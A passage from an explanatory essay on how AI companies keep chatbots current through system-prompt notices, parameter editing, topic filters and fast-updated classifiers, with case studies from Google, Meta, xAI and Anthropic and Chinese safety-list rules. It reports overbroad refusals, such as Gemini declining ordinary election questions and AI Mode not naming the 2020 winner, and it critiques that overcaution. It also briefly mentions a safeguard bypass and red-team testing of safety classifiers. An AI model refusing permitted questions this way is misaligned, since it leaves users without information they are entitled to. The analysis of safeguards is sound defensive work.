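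The paragraph also quotes a blog post that calls Opus 5 Anthropic's "next-most-capable model". That was reasonable in July, but the November prompt lists the newer Opus 5.5 a few paragraphs earlier, so the description is presumably out of date. Whoever revised the prompt evidently looked for model names to update and didn't reread the rest.

Prompts for older models can take longer to be corrected. The prompt Anthropic published for Haiku 4.5 on 18 January 2026 listed Opus 4.5 as the company's most recent Opus model. That became false when Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, but it stayed in the published prompt until 7 October. In those eight months the company also released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

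Careful wording limits the harm when information in a system prompt goes out of date. In 2025, Haiku 4.5's prompt listed a few ways to use Claude and then stated, "There are no other Anthropic products." In January 2026, Anthropic replaced that sentence with a warning that details might have changed since it last edited the prompt. An outdated list with this warning can still mislead, but the prompt no longer tells the model to deny that a new product exists.

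The export-controls notice follows the same principle, with fixed dates and a warning about later developments. "Anthropic restored access on July 1, 2026" will remain true whatever happens next. The election notice states its most important claim, that Trump "is the current president", with neither a date nor a warning. Anthropic will probably have retired both models by the time his term ends in January 2029. But if he left office early, the notice would immediately become false while still carrying the authority of the system prompt. "Took office on 20 January 2025 for a term ending in January 2029" would give nearly the same information and stay true even then.

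### Who decides what merits a notice

Haiku 4.5's prompt of 9 November does not mention the killing of Charlie Kirk or the capture of Nicolás Maduro, although both happened after the model's cutoff and chatbots had made well-publicised mistakes about them. It does explain a 19-day interruption in access to two Anthropic products.

This choice makes sense because people often ask a chatbot about the company behind it, and a denial would look like a cover-up. Anthropic also knows the facts first-hand, so it doesn't have to judge between conflicting news reports. A notice about Kirk's killing written on the first day could have spread a false rumour in every conversation. Even in a later notice, Anthropic would have had to take a position on the suspect's motive or carefully avoid taking one.

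But the choice also means that a company describes a controversy in which it is involved. The export-controls notice is restrained and includes an explicit request for a fair account. Another company could use the same method to give its model a flattering version of a scandal, and users would have no way to recognise it unless the prompt was public. Even an entirely true notice can favour its author by leaving things out. The export-controls notice leaves out the safeguard bypass that prompted the order, which happens to spare Anthropic some embarrassment, but it also leaves out the company's defence.

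Developers seem to respond faster to legal risk. Fable 5.1's prompt appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics, with a long new section forbidding the model to reproduce lyrics. Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. The passage he quotes covers what the model must refuse but doesn't mention the lawsuit, so it protects the company without informing users.

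### Changing the parameters instead

Researchers have also tried to write new facts directly into a model's parameters. If this worked reliably, a correction would take up no space in the prompt and would also reach developers who use the API.

The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats part of a model as a lookup table. When the model reads a company's name, for example, it forms a list of numbers k, called the key. Multiplying k by a grid of parameters W gives a second list, v = Wk, which helps later parts of the model produce facts about the company. To install a new chief executive, ROME first finds a value v* that makes the model give the new name. It then changes the grid so that this company's key, k*, produces v*:

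new W = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k* ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Here C summarises the keys the model forms on ordinary text, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. The formula sets uᵀk* to 1, so the company's key now gives v*. For any other key k, the output shifts by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by uᵀk. The method uses C to keep uᵀk small on average, but it is rarely zero. Each edit therefore slightly disturbs many other facts, and these disturbances add up over many edits.

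Another problem is that when one fact changes, related facts often change too. If a company has a new chief executive, then the old one no longer runs it, and the answer to "Where did the head of this company study?" changes as well. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) used about 5,000 edits to test whether edited models got such related facts right. Editing methods often failed to update them. A simple alternative, stating the new fact in the model's input, scored best, and this is essentially what a notice does.

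Later work found the editing methods weaker than early tests had suggested. Most of those tests gave the model the correct beginning of the answer as it produced the rest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues tested models without this help, and the average success rate fell from about 96% to 38.5%. Performance collapsed after 1,000 consecutive edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that repeated edits gradually weakened a model's other knowledge and then abruptly destroyed it.

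These experiments used models much smaller than today's leading ones, and newer methods may do less damage. But a company that edits parameters still has to repeat at least some of its safety tests, because it has changed the model. For a single disputed event, a notice is easier to write, inspect and withdraw than a parameter edit.

A model with a notice may answer a direct question about an event correctly while its other answers, including those about the event's consequences, still rest on outdated information. Similarly, some models repeated the year stated in the prompt but kept their old verb tenses. A company can reduce the risk of such inconsistencies by testing a notice with indirect questions, such as what a suspension meant for customers abroad.

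### When a prompt change causes new errors

Prompt edits are quick partly because they can skip the tests that a new model goes through, which also makes them risky. For several hours on 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok answered unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's salary, by discussing claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's normal review.

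xAI's account doesn't establish that the person was trying to keep Grok up to date, and the change was an instruction about a disputed subject, not a dated statement of fact. But a badly written notice could fail in the same way, because the text is present in every conversation and the model has to work out when it applies. This makes the last line of Anthropic's election notice, which tells the model not to bring up the subject unless it is relevant, more important than it looks.

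A short test before release would probably have caught the error. With the new text in place, an employee could ask the model 50 ordinary questions to check whether the subject comes up, then ask several about the subject itself. This would delay an urgent correction by minutes, which is worthwhile when the text will reach every user.

After the incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok posted the antisemitic remarks that the company partly blamed on another line in its instructions.

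## Topic filters and quickly updated classifiers

Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball because xAI's altered prompt was present in every conversation. A topic filter avoids this problem by acting only on messages about a listed subject. A company can therefore use one to take stronger measures than showing a notice, such as blocking answers, without affecting most users.

### From match to action

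The simplest filter compares each message with a list of keywords. An employee can add a word in minutes, but the filter only matches spelling. For example, after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, a filter for "Butler" would have caught questions about household staff and missed "Did someone shoot the former president?"

A classifier scores the whole message, for example from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to concern the topic. The company chooses a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. A lower threshold catches more relevant messages but also more irrelevant ones.

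A match can lead to several actions:

- A refusal replaces the answer with a fixed text.
- A redirect points the user to another source, with or without an answer.
- A banner appears next to the answer and leaves its text unchanged.
- A reminder adds text to the model's input, and the model then writes the answer.

A refusal or a banner works whatever the frozen model contains, while a reminder works only if the model follows it.

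### Gemini's election restrictions

In December 2023, Google announced that it would limit election questions in Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, and in its experimental AI search. Google's *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* (2023) attributes the limits to "an abundance of caution". SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that Google didn't give examples of the questions it would restrict.

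In March 2024, Google began applying Gemini's limits on election-related queries worldwide. The Guardian's *Google's AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024) reports that Gemini wouldn't answer "who is Donald Trump" or "tell me about President Biden". When people asked how to register to vote, it sent them to Google Search. MediaPost's *Google Places Further Restrictions On GenAI Products Ahead Of 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that Google later extended the limits to more of its AI products and said the limits covered candidates, voting processes and results.

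The filter was much broader than the risk required. Trump's biography up to 2023 was well within the model's knowledge, and the steps for registering to vote are public and change slowly. But a broad filter is easier to build, because detecting that a message concerns politics is simpler than predicting which political questions the model would get wrong.

Filters can also treat similar questions differently. The Guardian, citing the technology site 404 Media, reported that Gemini wouldn't answer "what is Palestine" but did answer similar questions about Israel. Google may not have intended this difference, but it looks like a political choice to users, who can see only the result.

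Daniel Susser, an information scientist at Cornell University, asked why people should trust Google's AI on health or money if it was too unreliable for elections. It's a fair question, since a wrong medical answer can do at least as much harm as a wrong polling date. Publicity may be one reason Google treats elections differently. The Guardian observes that AI companies seemed increasingly willing to block questions that could cause a public relations problem.

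### The attempt on Donald Trump's life

After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, Gemini answered questions about it with "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now". A Google spokesperson said the chatbot was "responding as intended", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* (2024).

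The filter prevented Gemini from denying an event missing from its training data, a mistake ChatGPT later made about the capture of Nicolás Maduro. It worked immediately because it already covered Trump. It probably would not have blocked questions about the shooting of someone unknown to the public.

Gemini's refusal included a link to Google Search, so users could still find the news. But that week, Search's autocomplete at first suggested older attacks, such as the one on Ronald Reagan, and not the one on Trump. Google said nobody had manually changed the suggestions, and it later updated the system. Users who already suspected the company of bias probably thought both failures came from the same policy.

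Meta, the owner of Facebook, added a block after the same event. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Joel Kaplan (2024), then a Meta vice-president, writes that chatbots are unreliable on events after their training, and that the first reports of the shooting were full of confusion and conspiracy theories, including claims that it never happened. The company therefore programmed Meta AI to give a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information.

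The block was reasonable for the first few hours, when the chance of a wrong answer was high. But officials and news organisations quickly confirmed the basic facts, and Meta left the block in place too long. Kaplan admits that the company should have updated the replies sooner.

Meta AI also gave some wrong answers, including a few that said the shooting hadn't happened. Kaplan attributes these to hallucination, the common term for a model making things up. He doesn't explain how they got past the block. The filter may have missed some questions because of their wording, or Meta may have already lifted it when the model gave these answers.

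A second error that week shows how matching can go wrong even when the original decision was right. Someone had altered a photograph of Trump raising his fist so that the Secret Service agents around him appeared to smile. Fact-checkers correctly labelled the altered picture as false. Meta's software then searched for near-identical pictures and put the same label on the real photograph, even though it didn't have the added smiles that were the reason for the label.

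### Grok's ballot deadlines

President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024, eight days after the shooting. Within hours, people were sharing a post containing Grok's false claim that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania. A missed deadline would have prevented the Democrats from putting a new candidate on the ballot there, but all nine states still allowed changes.

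Five of the states' chief election officials complained to Elon Musk in a letter that the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) published. They wrote that Grok had repeated the claim until 31 July and that screenshots had reached millions of people, although only paying subscribers could use the chatbot. Grok's disclaimer that users should check its answers hadn't stopped the claim from spreading.

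The officials asked X to direct election questions to CanIVote.org, a website run by state election officials, as ChatGPT already did. X chose Vote.gov instead. On 21 August it told Minnesota that anyone using election-related terms in a question to Grok would see a reference to that site, according to the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024).

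This was a limited improvement. ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn* (2024) reports that the reference to Vote.gov appeared before Grok's answer and didn't replace it, so a false answer could still follow. Vote.gov mainly helps people register, so it wouldn't have directly settled whether a party could still change its candidate. A filter that depends on election terms could also miss a question such as "Is it too late for Harris to replace Biden in Ohio?"

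X took ten days to correct the specific error and a month to add the general redirect. The error concerned existing deadlines, which Biden's withdrawal didn't change, but his withdrawal suddenly gave millions of people a reason to ask about them. A company that looks only for new facts will miss questions like these, about old facts that have become urgent.

### From refusals to official data

By the 2026 midterm elections, the main American chatbots were answering far more questions about voting. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes this change in Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude.

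Google's policy still varied by product and country. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American election-protection group States United, tested the AI Overviews above Google's search results. In late January 2026, Overviews on election questions averaged 224.5 words. From about 2 February, many consisted only of a nine-word introduction and a list of links. Spot checks suggested that Google still showed written summaries for other subjects on the same days.

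The lists contained 9.6 links on average, compared with 3.7 in the summaries. But 55.6% of the summaries had named the state's official election website in their text, and the lists had no such text, so voters got less help in choosing between sources. When the researchers asked Google's AI the reason for the change, they got an answer that mentioned accuracy and advertising revenue, though a model's account of its company's motives is weak evidence.

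On 9 September, Google announced a different approach for the midterms. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) explains that Gemini, AI Mode (Google's chatbot-style search) and AI Overviews would use official data for polling places and registration deadlines. The data come from state and local governments and from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that compiles voting information. The Associated Press would supply live results.

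A day later, Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that Gemini was still applying its older restrictions in Brazil to answers about elections, candidates and the electoral calendar. Google described this as a worldwide measure against outdated or false information. The difference from the earlier case suggests that Google relaxes its filter only where it has a data source to replace it.

When someone on claude.ai asks about voter registration, polling places, election dates or ballots, Anthropic shows a banner directing them to TurboVote, a service from Democracy Works. Anthropic introduced such banners in 2024 and planned a similar one for Brazil. It has since arranged for Democracy Works to supply voting information for each state directly to conversations. OpenAI has announced a partnership with the same organisation.

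Banners and data feeds both depend on recognising that a message is about voting. A banner leaves the model's text unchanged, while a feed gives the model the actual deadline to use in its answer. This is similar to a search, except that the company has chosen the source in advance, so the model doesn't have to pick between pages. The model still has to use the right entry for the user's state and copy it correctly.

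### What happened in the midterms

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a study of seven AI services for Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was close to what voters type. In an October sample, weeks before the vote, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or wrong fact, and 5.9% contained a mistake that could have led someone, for example, to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day.

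Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. One of Claude's errors was to give later registration deadlines than the real ones for a Michigan district, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Giving a deadline that is too late is worse than giving one that is too early, because a voter who trusts it may lose the chance to register. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

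The study scored the text of Claude's answers, which a banner doesn't change, so Claude's poor result doesn't mean that its banner failed to appear. A user on claude.ai might have seen the wrong deadline with a link to the right one beside it. Some users would follow the link, but a specific date in the answer gives them little reason to.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a harder test by The Washington Post. The newspaper asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. 48% didn't name the congressional district, and 22% of those that did got it wrong, so only about 41% of all the guides named the right district.

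ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, mainly because they usually didn't name one. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one in five addresses. ChatGPT also listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed two Wyoming candidates for state offices as opponents in a Senate race.

The partnerships with Democracy Works didn't prevent these errors. A filter for election questions matches many questions that an official feed doesn't cover. For example, a table of registration deadlines doesn't contain everything a voter guide needs, and the chatbots filled the gaps from the web. In one case, ChatGPT placed a Georgia county in the wrong district because it relied on a small test website.

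ChatGPT and Claude added a link to verified information below many answers. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, called this a step in the right direction but doubted that many people check official sources. After the Post contacted Amazon, the company stopped Alexa+ from producing voter guides, returning to Google's 2024 method for that one task.

The States United study found no factual errors in 402 answers from January and February, which seems to contradict these results. But its questions were simpler and covered mainly three states, and at least 79 of the answers were Google's lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. The study also didn't count leaving out a candidate as an error, though this could easily mislead a voter. ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor.

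In Gardner's summary, 32% of Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A classifier that works less well in Spanish could be part of the cause, but the figures can't show this because they combine refusals with technical failures.

NPR tested chatbots with requests for advice on whom to vote for, which a filter could have blocked. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were recommending candidates, and Bot Mutiny adds that four of the five in NPR's test produced lists. Gemini's 2024 restrictions would presumably have blocked these requests, along with every harmless question about the same candidates.

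None of these tests compared the same chatbot with and without its data feed, so they show how many errors remained but not how many the feeds prevented. They also took place before the count began, so they provide no evidence about the live results.

### AI Mode and the 2020 election

A week before the midterms, a filter appears to have stopped Google's AI Mode from saying who won the 2020 presidential election. In screenshots posted on 28 October, it instead referred users to the Federal Election Commission's official results. When they asked about 2016 or 2024, it named Donald Trump. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Google blamed a "technology gap" and that the problem seemed to be fixed by the next day.

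The frozen model almost certainly contained the answer. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) compared AI Mode with the Gemini app and found that the app named Biden. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) collects tests by other journalists who used software to make their connections seem to come from other countries. AI Mode answered directly when they appeared to be in Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada. It also named Biden for a journalist in Britain until she switched her apparent location to the United States.

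A difference by location suggests a layer around the model, most likely a filter for the American midterms. AI Mode also wouldn't answer a question about whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election, which is the kind of question such a filter would target. The filter may have blocked the 2020 question because people often discuss that result together with claims of fraud, which would raise a classifier's score. This is a guess, and as Molloy points out, nobody outside Google can check the company's explanation.

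Whatever the cause, the effect was lopsided. The chatbot confirmed Trump's two victories but would not confirm the defeat he denies. A company that tests a filter by counting wrong matches would record this as one harmless referral to an official source. Testing related questions together, such as who won each of the last three presidential elections, would have exposed the problem.

### Why most matches can be false alarms

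Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when its topic is rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages in a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, concern a new controversy. A classifier that detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other messages would flag 950 messages correctly and 4,995 incorrectly.

true flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

false flags: 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995

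Only 16% of the 5,945 flagged messages are about the controversy. The classifier also misses 50 relevant messages, which go to the frozen model as usual.

In general, if p is the share of messages on the topic, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p)).

The result depends heavily on p. If the controversy grows to 5% of messages, the same classifier produces 47,500 true flags and 4,750 false ones, so 91% of its flags are correct. The same filter may therefore work well at the height of a scandal and badly a month later. For half of the flags to be correct at the original 0.1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, less than a fifth of its assumed value.

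Whether 4,995 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the filter does when it finds a match. An unnecessary banner is a small annoyance, but an unnecessary refusal deprives a user of an answer that was probably fine. In this example, the filter would refuse five irrelevant questions for every relevant one it blocked, which is a good reason to reserve refusals for topics on which a wrong answer would do serious harm.

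A second check can remove many of the false alarms with little extra computation. Suppose a larger model examines only the 5,945 flagged messages, keeps 95% of the true flags and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 903 true flags and 500 false ones remain, so 64% of the remaining flags are correct, and the larger model has processed only 0.6% of the traffic. This assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is optimistic for ambiguous messages.

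### Three ways to update a classifier

A company that wants to add a new controversy to its classifier needs to do so within hours. In 2023, Google was testing language models for this kind of work and wrote that they could make its enforcement of content rules faster and more adaptable. There are now three main methods, though most of the published measurements concern sentiment or dangerous content, not news.

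One method is to retrain a small classifier on a few labelled examples. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) introduced SetFit, which does this in two steps. It first trains a small language model on pairs of example texts, so that the model gives texts with the same label similar lists of numbers and texts with different labels dissimilar ones. It then trains a simple classifier on those numbers. Pairing helps when labelled data is scarce, because 16 examples yield 120 different pairs.

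With eight examples for each label, training took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor and cost a few cents. On a set of customer reviews, the resulting classifier was competitive with a larger model trained in the usual way on about 3,000 examples. Reviews are easy to classify because words such as "excellent" and "broken" indicate the correct label. Eight questions about a scandal, however, would cover only a fraction of the ways people ask about it.

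A second method starts from a written rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for information about chemical weapons. Employees list the kinds of content the rule permits and forbids. A language model then generates many examples of both, varying their language and style, and the company trains a classifier on them. To cover something new, employees edit the rule and repeat the process.

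In an automated test with 10,000 harmful requests, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced the computation needed for classification about fortyfold compared with a simpler design, partly by using a lightweight first check to decide which conversations need a more intensive one.

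This method is less reliable for recent news because the model that writes the examples is also frozen and has no information about the controversy beyond what the rule contains. It can write hundreds of versions of a question about a named scandal, but they won't include a nickname that people invent for the scandal the next day.

The third method needs no training for the new topic. The company gives a general model the rule with each message, and the model determines whether the rule applies. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They output a decision and the reasoning behind it, so an employee can see why a message matched and reword the rule.

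OpenAI tested the models by giving them several rules at once and counting a case as correct only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%. These figures look low because the standard is strict. A model that was right on each rule 86% of the time would get five independent rules all right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47). OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than this method.

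The method is also slow and uses a lot of computing power, because a large model has to generate its reasoning for each message. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally and reported that safety reasoning had taken up as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. It reduces this load by using small classifiers to select which messages the tool examines.

| | Retraining on a few examples | Examples generated from a rule | Rule given to a general model |
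|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | About eight labelled messages per category | A written rule and a model to write examples | A written rule |
| Time to deploy | Under a minute of training, plus labelling and testing | Probably hours to days, for generation, training and testing | Immediate once the rule is written and tested |
| Measured accuracy | Competitive with about 3,000 examples on one set of reviews | 4.4% of harmful requests succeeded, down from 86% | 46.3% on a strict test with several rules |
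| Added computation | Very little | 23.7% in 2025, much less in the 2026 version | High, since a large model reasons about each message |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which method is most accurate. The other rows suggest using the methods in sequence. On the first morning, a general model could apply a written rule to messages flagged by a broad keyword list. By the afternoon, once an employee has checked a sample of the model's decisions, those decisions could be used to train a small classifier that needs little enough compute to run on every message.

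### Classifiers go out of date too

A classifier is also a frozen model, so its accuracy declines as people begin to talk about new events in new words. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues measured this in *Time Waits for No One!* (2022) on eight tasks, using texts from social media, news, science and reviews that covered five years or more. Models generally did worse on texts from outside the period they were trained on, though how much worse varied between tasks.

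The researchers also found that further training on unlabelled text from the new period repaired only a little of the damage, while new labelled examples from that period helped much more. A company updating a classifier would therefore gain more from labelling some of this week's questions than from training it on recent news articles.

*Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) examines the detection of hate speech against immigrants in Italian tweets. The subject stayed the same, but the events people were reacting to changed from month to month. The classifier's performance depended strongly on how close in time its training examples were to the tweets it judged. When trained on data from a suitable recent period, it needed fewer examples than an older type of classifier.

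These studies used much smaller models than today's, which may cope better with unfamiliar wording. Giving the rule to a general model also avoids relying on old labelled examples, but someone has to keep the rule up to date.

### Why a label can't supply the facts

A classifier produces only a score or a label, so even one that recognised every question about the shooting in Butler couldn't have provided the information that Trump had survived. The label "This message is about the attempt on Trump's life" would have been as accurate on the first evening, before the gunman was identified, as it was a week later, when his name was widely known.

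When a filter or classifier flags a conversation, the software can help the model get the information it needs to answer accurately. It could add a notice only to relevant conversations, or require a web search before the model answers. A required search would probably have prevented the denials of Maduro's capture, and a false alarm would only cause an unnecessary search.

Elections are the easiest case because other organisations already maintain the facts in a standard form. States publish their election deadlines, Democracy Works collects them, and The Associated Press reports the vote count. No organisation keeps a comparable record of plagiarism accusations and which ones inquiries have rejected. A company can quickly build a filter for that kind of controversy, but it still has to have an employee write the notice or rely on search results.

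## What it costs to keep topic lists current

An entry here is anything a company maintains by hand for one subject, such as a notice in a system prompt, a keyword in a topic filter or a topic description for a classifier. Adding a notice or keyword is quick. Most of the work comes earlier, when someone has to notice the controversy, and months later, when someone has to remember that the entry exists.

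### The work behind one entry

| Task | What the work grows with |
|---|---|
| Noticing the controversy | Countries and subjects watched, and hours of the day covered |
| Deciding whether it needs an entry | Controversies noticed, including the ones rejected |
| Writing and translating the entry | New entries × languages |
| Testing it | New entries × languages × models |
| Deploying it | New entries × models and products |
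| Reviewing it | Live entries |
| Removing it | Entries whose subject has faded, or which newer training data cover |

Companies have been slow both to add entries to their topic lists and to remove them. X took ten days to correct Grok's claim about ballot deadlines, and Meta has admitted leaving its generic reply about the assassination attempt on Donald Trump in place too long. Such admissions are rare, and American chatbot companies disclose little about how many entries they keep or who maintains them.

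The testing workload grows fastest. A company with five models and ten languages has to test each entry in 50 combinations, so five new entries a week require 250 checks. Software can run these checks, but a person still has to read the answers that look wrong.

### How the list grows

Once a list has settled down, its size follows from two numbers:

live entries = new entries per week × weeks each entry stays live.

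The average number of live entries on a topic list equals the number added each week times the average number of weeks each is kept. This is Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory. As an invented example, suppose a company adds 5 entries a week and keeps each for 26 weeks. It will have 130 live entries, and checking each one every two weeks will take 65 reviews a week.

If a review takes half an hour, 65 reviews take 32.5 hours. If researching, writing, translating and testing a new entry takes eight hours, five entries take another 40. The total is 72.5 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs. Noticing controversies may need more people than the rest of the work, because keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four employees working about 40 hours each. Software can scan the news overnight, but somebody has to be available when it finds something.

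The 130 entries become 1,300 texts in ten languages, and if a court overturns a verdict, all ten versions of that entry need the same correction. With five models, 6,500 combinations of entry, language and model could go wrong.

A new team could easily underestimate the work, because no entries expire in the first 26 weeks. After eight weeks the list has only 40 entries, less than a third of its eventual size. If nobody removes entries, the list keeps growing, and after two years it has 520 entries and needs 260 reviews a week.

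The least certain number is how long an entry must stay on the list. A block on a breaking story may be useful for only a few days, but a notice that makes up for missing training data may have to stay as long as the model is in use. Anthropic included the notice about the 2024 US election in its first published prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, on 15 October 2025, and the notice was still there on 9 November 2026, almost 56 weeks later. If every entry lasted that long, adding 5 a week would lead to 280 live entries and 140 reviews a week.

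A fixed two-week interval is also a poor schedule, since facts change most in the first days. It gives each entry 13 reviews over 26 weeks. Reviewing each entry daily in the first week and every five weeks afterwards would take 12. The total would fall slightly, to 60 reviews a week, and most of them would happen when the entry is most likely to be wrong.

### Harm during the delay

Until an entry exists, users get whatever the model and its search tool produce. The number of wrong answers in that time depends on how quickly people ask. Suppose interest in a controversy halves every h days. The share of all questions still to come after a delay of d days is then

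share still to come = 2^(−d/h).

An entry can improve only those later answers. The table applies the formula to one invented delay and three real ones from earlier cases.

| Delay before the correction | Interest halves every day | Interest halves every week | Interest halves every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 10 days (Grok's ballot error) | 0.1% | 37% | 79% |
| 31 days (X's redirect to Vote.gov) | under 0.1% | 5% | 49% |
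| 117 days (Haiku 4.5's export-controls notice) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 7% |

Suppose people ask a chatbot a total of 200,000 questions about an event, interest halves daily, and the chatbot gets 10% of the answers wrong until its topic list has an entry on the event. If the entry takes a day to arrive, the chatbot will have given 10,000 wrong answers by then. An entry that arrives after a week can prevent only about 156 of the 20,000 wrong answers the chatbot would give without one, but it costs as much to write and review as an entry that arrives in an hour.

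Real interest doesn't decline so smoothly. An arrest or a trial brings people back, so a late entry can be worth more than the formula implies. A very early entry also risks repeating a false report. But the formula suggests that a company with a small budget would probably do better to publish five entries on the first day than 20 a fortnight later.

### China's required lists

The clearest official figures for a list of this kind come from China, where companies assess their models' safety before filing them with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, covers those assessments. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025 and has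 the same minimum list sizes.

| List | Minimum size | Minimum frequency of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive keywords | 10,000 | Weekly |
| Questions that might produce unsafe answers | 2,000 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | None given in 2024, apparently monthly in 2025 |

The keywords must cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system or harming the national image, and need at least 200 keywords each. Nine concern discrimination and need at least 100 each. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, a quarter of the list, and the company chooses the rest.

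Neither document specifies how many keywords must change in a weekly update, so adding a single word might be enough. Rearranging the formula for live entries gives a better idea of the work. Keeping 10,000 keywords current takes about 192 new ones a week if keywords stay useful for a year on average, or about 38 if they last five years. Many listed subjects, such as separatism, stay sensitive for decades, but the words people use for them change faster.

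The list sizes and update intervals are less binding than they look. TC260 requires "timely" updates but uses "should" for the sizes and intervals, and missing a "should" provision doesn't affect the overall result of a company's assessment. The 2025 standard uses firmer wording, but the lists appear in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question how enforceable its stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models. A December 2025 Wall Street Journal article took a different view of Chinese chatbot rules in general. The Wire China (2025) lists it with the summary that Beijing "is enforcing tough rules".

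The 2025 standard also adds work that isn't reflected in the length of a list. Test questions must now cover every language the service supports. Companies that run a model on phones or other devices must regularly update the keyword list on each device when it is online. A phone that stays offline keeps its old list and its old model.

These lists are evidence of how much maintenance a government thinks a large list needs. They exist largely for political control, so they are no guide to which subjects a company elsewhere should cover.

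### What compliance takes

Companies seem to prepare far more than the minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the internet regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and related subjects. These figures are 10 to 35 times the written minimum for test questions and 10 to 20 times the minimum for refusals. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and its figures are older than the national standard.

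Approval was also slow. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report from the same month in which someone who had been through the process described "a bit of guessing and adjusting". The company needed two attempts and months of work to get its model approved. This is one person's account, and neither article gives the cost of keeping the lists current after approval.

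The standard requires people to check at least 1,000 of a model's answers to the general test questions, 300 to questions it should refuse and 300 to questions it should answer. If each takes two minutes, checking these 1,600 answers takes roughly 53 hours. Software must check another 1,000 answers. The company has to repeat the safety assessment after every important model update, and somebody has to keep the question lists up to date between assessments.

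The standard also requires monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. Their duties include following national policy and analysing complaints from outside. The drafters evidently didn't expect software alone to notice new issues.

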